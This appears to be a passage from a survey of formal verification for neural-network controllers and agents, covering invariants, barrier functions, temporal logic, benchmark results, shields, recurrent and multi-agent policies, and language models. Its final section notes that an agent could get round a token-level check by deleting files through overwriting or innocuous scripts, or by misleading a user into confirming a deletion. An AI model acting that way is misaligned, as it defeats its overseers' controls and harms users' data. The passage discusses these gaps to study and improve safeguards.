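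Amir and colleagues note that finding a useful invariant is undecidable, so no algorithm always succeeds. Their tool has a partly automatic search that moves one end of an interval until the verifier's answer changes. For Aurora, the search bounds how sharply the network can cut its rate under excellent conditions. This bound is a rule in standard form about one decision, and it becomes part of an invariant only when combined with a proof about the next state.

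The same search showed that Aurora networks with similar rewards can fail to slow down in different situations. Some failed only when packet loss had recently varied by at least a factor of two. In others, the failures depended on the level of loss rather than its variation.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function describes an invariant with a formula. It assigns each state x a number b(x) that is at most 0 in the initial states and above 0 in the bad ones. If b(x) ≤ 0 always implies b(x′) ≤ 0 for the next state x′, a run that starts in an initial state never reaches a bad one. For the car, b = v²/10 − distance works.

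A Lyapunov function can prove that the agent reaches its goal. It assigns each state a number L(x) that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and lower after every step. For u = −0.5x, L(x) = x² works, because x² falls to a quarter of its value at each step.

A proof that L falls is not enough to bound the agent's arrival time, because the decreases could become smaller and smaller. Suppose the goal is to come within 0.1 of zero. x² starts at 1 or less and falls by at least 0.0075 per step outside that region, so the agent arrives within 134 steps. Using the stronger fact that x² falls by three quarters at each step gives the exact worst case of four steps.

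For complicated systems, researchers train a second network to serve as the barrier or Lyapunov function. Marzari and colleagues point out that the verification problem remains, because someone must then verify the second network. Researchers can join the policy, the model of the environment and two copies of the second network into one network that outputs L(x′) − L(x). Requiring this output to be negative throughout a box is then a rule in standard form. Very close to the target, the true decrease is almost zero, so even a slight overestimate of the output can make the check fail. A proof therefore often has to leave out a small region around the target.

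### Temporal logic

Many requirements are more complicated than "avoid this" or "reach that". Linear temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually":

□ ¬collision

◇ target

The first formula means that there is never a collision, and the second that the agent reaches the target at some point. The operators can also be combined, as in □◇office, which requires the agent to visit the office again and again, because at every moment there must be another visit to come.

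Leaving out brackets can change what a formula means. Manganaris and colleagues give an example in which a robot must never enter a conference room while it is occupied. They print this part as □C_busy ⇒ ¬C. By the usual convention, □ ("always") applies only to C_busy, so the formula means that if the room is occupied forever, the robot is not in it at the start. The intended rule is □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C).

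Signal temporal logic adds numbers and deadlines. A requirement on an adaptive cruise control, for example, is

□[0,5] (distance − 1.4 × own speed ≥ 10)

which must hold at every moment of the first five seconds. The logic also measures how well a run satisfies the formula. If the left-hand side never falls below 13, the run satisfies the rule with a margin of 3.

To check a formula in linear temporal logic, a tool can translate it into an automaton, a small machine that reads the run step by step and records progress. Three automaton states are enough for the requirement to keep visiting two offices. The verifier then analyses every combination of environment state and automaton state. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined system can be exponentially larger than the original. The plain formula □ ¬collision requires only a definition of a bad state, so the methods already described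 can check it.

### Probability bounds for random environments

If any gust of wind is possible, no drone can satisfy "never crash". The specification can instead limit the probability of entering a bad state within N steps. With finitely many states and known transition probabilities P(x, x′), this can be calculated exactly. Let pₙ(x) be the probability of entering a bad state within n steps from x. It is 1 if x is bad. Otherwise p₀(x) = 0, and

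pₙ(x) = sum over x′ of P(x, x′) × pₙ₋₁(x′)

The cost depends on the number of states. Six variables with 100 values each already give 10¹² of them.

Barrier functions have a probabilistic version that doesn't require listing the states. Suppose a function b is never negative, is at least 1 in every bad state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. Then the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most b(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state. For example, suppose a robot moves one pace left or right with equal probability until it reaches a dock at 0 or a cliff at 10. The function b(x) = x/10 stays the same on average, so a robot that starts at 2 falls off the cliff with probability at most 0.2, however long it runs.

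A limit on the chance of a violation at each decision also limits the chance over a whole run, provided it holds in every state the agent can reach. For example, if an agent makes one decision per second and each has at most a one-in-a-million chance of a violation, the chance of any violation in an hour is at most 0.36%. A violation rate cannot supply the per-decision limit, because it is an average over a box of inputs and the chance in a particular state may be higher.

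Other methods sample complete runs and report a level of confidence. If 4,603 independent runs contain no failure, the failure probability is below 0.1% with 99% confidence. The user does not have to specify the transition probabilities, but the simulator that generates the runs must reproduce them.

### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP is an annual event for closed-loop analysis tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks, several of which contain more than one problem. The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, so they are far smaller than the largest networks in the competition for networks in isolation.

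In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested a new tool, CLIPPER, on 12 problems from the previous year's event. Like whiRL, it unrolls the loop, but it computes linear bounds across all the steps at once and runs on graphics processors. When the bounds are too wide, it can split the initial box, a neuron, or the range of a state partway through the run. In a test with a fixed number of splits, allowing splits partway through the run made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial box.

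The table compares the two sets of results. The running times are only roughly comparable because ARCH-COMP uses continuous time, CLIPPER uses discrete steps, and the hardware differs.

| Problem | State variables | Steps | ARCH-COMP 2026 | CLIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | Proved by 4 tools, 0.1 to 3.2 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| TORA (moving cart), first controller | 4 | 20 | Proved by 3, 2.9 to 66 s | Proved, 0.7 s |
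| TORA, two other controllers | 4 | 10 | Proved by 4, 0.04 to 7.1 s | Property fails |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | Proved by 3, 7.1 to 10.5 s | Proved, 79 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | Proved by 3, violated according to 1 | Property fails |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | Proved by 3, 3.2 to 7.2 s | Proved, 3.5 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | Proved by 2, 135 and 412 s | Proved, 865 s |
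| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | Proved by 4, 2.3 to 33 s | Proved, 106 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Proved by 2, 33 and 3,466 s | No answer |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Violated | Property fails |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No answer | No answer |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | Proved by 1 for a smaller initial set, 227 s | Not tested |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight properties that hold. For the four that fail, it computed reachable sets in 0.1 to 14.6 seconds, and random sampling provided the evidence that they fail. Akinwande and colleagues count these ten properties as solved and credit CORA, the next best tool, with eight. CORA was faster on the unicycle and both navigation problems, probably because CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes and the sets rotate as the vehicle turns.

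The proofs cover short runs from small sets of initial states. In the cruise-control problem, the controlled car's speed starts between 30 and 30.2, and the run lasts five seconds. CartPole is difficult because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run takes 500 steps. Only CORA proved the CartPole specification, after shrinking the initial range of every variable to 40% of its original width.

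Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of spacecraft docking to its nonlinear speed limit, which falls as the spacecraft approaches its target. The limit also leaves little room for overestimation, since in one corner of the initial set the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403. One tool, JuliaReach, could prove the property after halving the range of initial velocities.

The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster. Its proof for a double pendulum now takes 14 minutes instead of 40. Closed-loop problems have no common file format, and their specifications are still plain text.

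The training method can affect how long a check takes as much as the choice of tool does. For the navigation robot, CORA took 412 seconds to check the standard controller and 2.3 seconds to check one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

### Overriding the policy at run time

If a policy fails verification, engineers can add a program, called a shield, that corrects its actions while it runs. The shield checks each proposed action against an invariant and replaces any action that would take the agent outside it. If the shield and the model of the environment are correct, the agent stays in the invariant whatever the network proposes, so the safety proof does not depend on the network.

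A shield on the unsafe controller u = +0.5x keeps the system within [−1, 1] but never returns it to the center. At x = 0.759, the controller outputs a move of about 0.38, which would take x past 1. The shield shortens the move to 0.241, so x stops at exactly 1. At every later step, the controller outputs 0.5 and the shield reduces it to 0, so x stays at the edge, where even a tiny measurement error could let x leave the interval.

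Another approach is to switch to a backup controller whenever the input lies in one of the violating regions that a verifier has mapped. The lookup takes little compute, since comparing five inputs with even 2,462 boxes takes fewer than 25,000 comparisons. Building the backup controller is harder, because it must be safe in exactly the situations that the network handles badly. If sampling produced the map, it may also miss some violations.

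An override changes which states the agent visits next, and the policy may have had little training in those states. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest writing the override into the transition relation so that the verifier analyses both together. A cautious shield can also block so many useful actions that the agent never finishes its task. Marzari and colleagues report that researchers have so far demonstrated shields mainly in small environments with discrete states.

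### When the model is wrong

All of these guarantees depend on a model of the environment. If T allows transitions that cannot occur, a proof is still valid, but a counterexample may be impossible in reality. If T omits a transition that can occur, the proof may be wrong. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore let T allow extra transitions when they cannot describe the environment exactly. For Aurora, this means that a proof doesn't depend on a detailed model of internet traffic.

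A permissive model requires a policy with a margin of safety. Suppose the motor in the controller example has an unknown strength g, and a disturbance w also moves the point:

x′ = x + gu + w

With u = −0.5x, the next position is (1 − 0.5g)x + w. If g lies between 0.5 and 2, the first term is at most 0.75 in size, so [−1, 1] remains an invariant for disturbances of up to 0.25. If g could be as low as 0.2, the limit on disturbances falls to 0.1.

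Whether a property holds can depend on how time is modeled. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. Three tools proved the property for this model. The fourth, immrax, models the network as updating continuously and found a violation. The property also fails in the discrete-time version that Akinwande and colleagues used. All three cases have the same controller and initial states.

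*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) had already reported such disagreements for the single pendulum and for attitude control. In the 2026 report, the table lists a violation for immrax on attitude control, but the text describes a successful proof. A digital controller normally holds each command until the next update, so the proof by the other three tools is the most relevant result for such a controller.

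The model also has to describe how people behave. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot has some choice in how hard to accelerate. When the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, two tools proved it safe for ten seconds if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but both found a violation if the pilot always chooses the one that brings it closer to the intruder aircraft.

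One open problem that Marzari and colleagues list is that the environment may change or differ from the model. A runtime monitor can partly address this by checking whether T allows each new state. If it does not, the proof no longer applies and a backup controller can take over. The monitor detects the error only after the unexpected step has happened, so the agent must still be far enough from harm for the backup to work.

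## Policies with memory, other agents or language inputs

Even with a correct model of the environment, someone has to specify which inputs to check. For a controller with five measurements, they can be given as ranges of distances, angles and speeds. The set of inputs is much harder to describe when the policy remembers earlier observations, several agents act at once, or the input is text.

### Policies with memory

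A robot in a corridor may need to remember a door it can no longer see. A recurrent neural network can store such information in a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step from the previous hidden state and the new observation. The robot's action then depends on the hidden state as well as the current observation. Aurora, the network that controls sending rates, needs no hidden state because it receives its last ten sets of statistics as ordinary inputs. People can read those inputs, whereas the numbers in a hidden state get their meaning from training and have no labels.

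Marzari and colleagues define verification for such a policy f with a fixed current observation o and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The policy violates the property if and only if

there is a realizable hidden state h such that f(h, o) ∈ Y

A hidden state is realizable if some history that the agent can actually go through produces it.

A verifier can treat the hidden state as extra inputs and check a box of hidden states, but the box will usually contain some that no history produces. Suppose one hidden value is 1 if the door was open when the robot last saw it, and another is 1 if it was shut. Only the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) can occur, but the smallest box around them also contains (1, 1), which would mean the door was both open and shut. Training never included that pair. Which hidden states can occur also depends on the environment and the policy's actions, so a verifier cannot tell from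 the network alone which ones to include.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on robots that cross a grid and see only the neighboring cells. On a 4 × 4 grid, a policy with four hidden values chose an action leading to a collision for 23.87% of hidden states drawn evenly from the whole box, and for 1.44% of realizable hidden states.

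The tool RNN-ProVe records the hidden states that occur at each location during training and trains a classifier to recognize realizable ones. It then samples up to a million hidden states, discards those the classifier rejects, and reports how many of the rest lead to a violation. This takes a few hundredths of a second. An exact method using the same classifier took 1,051 seconds with eight hidden values and had not finished after 45 minutes with twelve.

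The classifier can hide a real failure by rejecting a rare but realizable history, whereas a box that is too large only causes false alarms. The estimates are also imprecise when violations are rare. On a 16 × 16 grid, RNN-ProVe reported a violation rate of 0.79% with a margin of error of 2.61 percentage points, so the result does not show whether there are any violations.

### Unrolling the memory

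Unrolling avoids the need to guess which hidden states are realizable. The verifier starts from the known initial hidden state and computes forward, using a model of the environment. If it uses boxes at each step, however, the unrealizable states come back. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give an example with one hidden value z, which starts at 0, and two inputs in [0, 1]:

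z′ = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z)

The first inner term is never larger than the second, so z stays at 0. Interval propagation does not track this relationship, so the computed range of z is [0, 1] after one step, [0, 2] after two and [0, 3] after three.

Hosseini and his co-authors use such bounds only as a first attempt. If the bounds are too wide, their tool encodes all the steps exactly in an optimization problem. They tested it on a simulated lunar lander whose policy has two recurrent layers of 32 units, and checked whether the lander's tilt would be within a limit after a given number of steps. For the strictest tilt limit, a method from 2019 took 8,649 seconds for five steps and exceeded the time limit of 10,000 seconds for six. The new tool took 50 seconds for five steps and 396 seconds for ten.

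They also found inductive invariants that include the hidden state. With these, they proved that a CartPole policy with two layers of 16 units keeps the pole balanced forever from one starting position. The proof applies to a piecewise-linear approximation of CartPole's equations of motion.

How fast the boxes grow depends on how the network updates its memory. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) built a small LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with two hidden units. Its true hidden states stay in a range proportional to the uncertainty in the input, but however small that uncertainty is, the computed box grows to a width of at least 0.94, in a network whose hidden values can only lie between −1 and 1. Other designs, such as Mamba, multiply each hidden value by a factor between 0 and 1 and add a new term, without mixing the hidden values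 with one another. For these, Xie and Alanwar proved that repeating the steps adds no error beyond what arises in computing the factors and terms.

### Replacing the memory with a finite machine

Another approach turns the network into a machine with a few memory states. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) add a layer that converts the hidden state into a short list of entries, each −1, 0 or 1. Three entries give at most 27 memory states. They run the modified policy many times, record which memory state follows which, and combine the resulting controller with a finite model of the environment. A standard tool can then calculate the probability that the controller meets a temporal-logic specification.

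The controllers in the experiments had between 2 and 16 memory states, and the largest environment had 160,000 states. In that environment, a controller with nine memory states had a 0.98 probability of reaching its target without hitting an obstacle. Producing and checking it took 8,173 seconds.

The guarantee applies to the controller, not to the original network, which may act differently. Engineers can solve this by deploying the controller instead of the network, if the controller performs well enough.

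### Several agents

Marzari and colleagues extend their definition to teams that cooperate but act separately. A team violates its specification if and only if at least one member has a realizable hidden state for which its own policy gives an unsafe output. A verifier can therefore check the members one at a time or in parallel.

If two robots are on opposite sides of a doorway wide enough for one, and each has the rule "enter the doorway if it is empty", both can observe that it is empty, enter and collide. Neither robot has broken its rule, so there is no violation under the definition. The rule requires the collision, since a robot could avoid it only by disobeying. A weaker rule, "never enter an occupied doorway", doesn't require the robots to enter but still allows both to enter at the same time.

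The missing requirement is about the pair: the robots must not both enter in the same step. A verifier can check this by joining the two networks. Let e₁ be the first robot's score for entering minus its best score for any other action, and let e₂ be the same for the second robot. Both robots enter when e₁ and e₂ are both positive, so the rule is

if the two observations lie in the box, then min(e₁, e₂) ∈ (−∞, 0)

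This is again in standard form, but the box now covers pairs of observations. It may include pairs that cannot occur, such as one robot seeing a doorway empty while the other sees the same doorway occupied.

Two robots with identical networks and identical observations can satisfy this rule only by both staying out. If nothing changes and they have no memory or randomness, they will wait forever. Giving one robot priority solves the problem. Robot A enters if the doorway is empty, and robot B enters only if the doorway is empty and A is not waiting. Separate checks are then enough to prevent simultaneous entry, as long as B can reliably detect A, because someone analyzed the robots together before writing the rules. According to the survey, it is an open question when separate checks guarantee the safety of a team in general.

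A separate rule for each agent suits some tasks well. Marzari and Marchesini tested two robots that must push a box together. The rule is that each robot must push when it is in position, so the joint push happens if both obey. The researchers report the higher of the two robots' violation rates as the team's result, which on a 20 × 20 grid was 1.73% of that robot's realizable hidden states. But the push fails if either robot fails, so the team's failure rate could be up to twice as high.

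Hosseini and colleagues analyzed teams of two and four agents as one system, for up to nine steps. Each policy had two recurrent layers of eight units. The running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. They checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps returning to one. As printed, the results show that it stays but doesn't keep returning. An agent that stays at a landmark also satisfies the specification for returning, so the paper probably has the two formulas swapped.

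### Boxes around text

Neural networks represent a word or sentence as a list of numbers called an embedding, and training places the embeddings of texts with similar meanings close together. Some systems embed a whole sentence and pass the embedding to a small classifier. Language models split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and embed each one.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, use the example of a chatbot that must recognize when a user asks whether it is a human. An obvious specification requires the classifier to give the same label throughout a box around the embedding of "Are you a robot?" But most points in an embedding space do not correspond to any sentence, whereas every point in a small box around a photograph is also an image. The box may therefore contain no sentence except the original, in which case a proof covers no other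 way of asking the question.

A larger box may include sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If the box contains both sentences, a classifier that satisfies the specification gives one of them the wrong label.

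Their experiments confirmed this trade-off. Smaller boxes were easier to verify but contained fewer new sentences with the intended meaning. Boxes built from examples did better on both counts. To build one, the researchers altered a sentence with typos, word changes or rephrasing, embedded all the versions, rotated the axes to fit the data, and took the smallest box around them. The alterations can change the meaning, as in one of the paper's examples, which turns "How long will I be contagious?" into "How many years will I be contagious?"

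The proofs also cover only the classifier, not the much larger network that computes the embeddings. We can embed a particular sentence and check whether it falls inside the box, but we can't tell from the box's limits which sentences it contains.

Boxes for individual words are easier to interpret. Xie and Alanwar use the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a word and up to eight similar words. If each of 100 words has eight alternatives, one pass through the network covers all 9¹⁰⁰ (about 3 × 10⁹⁵) possible texts. Their method can also cover a passage repeated any number of times before a document, even if each copy has different changes.

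The tests used small models. On one task, models with a simple recurrent design kept most of their guarantees and more than 80% accuracy, but Mamba's accuracy fell below 78% in two of three training runs. The more successful models retained no detectable trace of a document after 4,096 further tokens, so forgetting may explain part of their robustness to long texts.

### The largest language models

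For models with a billion parameters or more, researchers have verified parts of the network rather than its answers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines replacement networks, which are interpretable networks trained to imitate part of a language model. The property requires that, for every input in a set, the original and the replacement differ by at most δ in every output. If the set is a box, this property is in standard form, because each difference must lie in [−δ, δ].

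Ladner and Althoff report bounds for individual layers of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and of four other models with about one to two billion parameters. Verifiers do not yet scale to any of the full models, so the input set for each layer comes from sampled variations of a sentence. A variation outside the sample could produce values outside that set. They propose verifying a whole model by showing that each block's outputs stay inside the next block's input box. For the sixth layer of GPT-2, the sets they can currently handle are about five times too small for this.

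Some robustness properties are false, so even better verifiers could not prove them. Replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's predicted next token in 21% of cases. Some of those changes may be harmless, since a sentence can often continue in several acceptable ways.

Other tools check a model's answers, but only for one prompt at a time. *BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a response satisfies a property that a program can check. It explores responses token by token and adds up their probabilities. For example, if responses with a total probability of 0.7 satisfy the property, others with a total of 0.1 violate it, and the rest are unexplored, the true probability lies between 0.7 and 0.9. This is an output interval for an input set of one prompt, so it does not cover even a small change in wording. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language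 Model Outputs* (2025) also fixes the prompt, and considers only the most likely tokens up to a maximum length.

### Agents that use tools

A language-model agent reads instructions, web pages and the results of earlier actions, and writes commands that other programs carry out. Only narrow requirements on such an agent have a known statement as intervals on inputs and outputs:

| Requirement | Known interval statement? |
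|---|---|
| For one text and listed synonyms, the next token never begins a "delete" command | Yes, a box of embeddings and a comparison of token scores |
| A classifier labels every point in a box as a question about the chatbot's identity | Yes, the same form as local robustness |
| A network that outputs a payment amount never exceeds $100 | Yes, an upper limit on one output |
| Never delete a file without the user's permission | No |
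| Never follow instructions hidden in a web page | No |
| Never mislead the user | No |

The last three requirements depend on what texts mean. Nobody knows how to describe "the user has not given permission" as a box of embeddings, because permission can take countless forms and may depend on something the user wrote an hour earlier. Outputs are just as difficult to specify. The agent can delete a file with a "delete" command, by overwriting it, or by running a script with a harmless name, so limiting one token's score does not prevent the deletion.

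Writing a single command also takes many evaluations of the network, since each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. The model is therefore in a closed loop with its own output even before any tool acts. An interval rule about the next token is a single-step rule, so it does not determine what the complete command will do.

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) writes that language-model agents "lack the formal backbone needed for correctness". He proposes that a language model translate goals into temporal logic and write a program that models the environment, for a verifier to check. This could make specifications for whole runs easier to write. But the verifier would work from the translation, so the proof would not cover any condition that the language model left out.

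Ordinary code can enforce some requirements without a proof about the network, such as the $100 limit on payments, just as it can enforce the limits on the cruise control's acceleration. It can also block every change to a file until the user presses a confirmation button, provided the agent cannot press the button itself or reach the file another way. The button replaces the condition "the user has given permission" with one that a program can check, but a misleading description from the agent may still lead the user to confirm a deletion.
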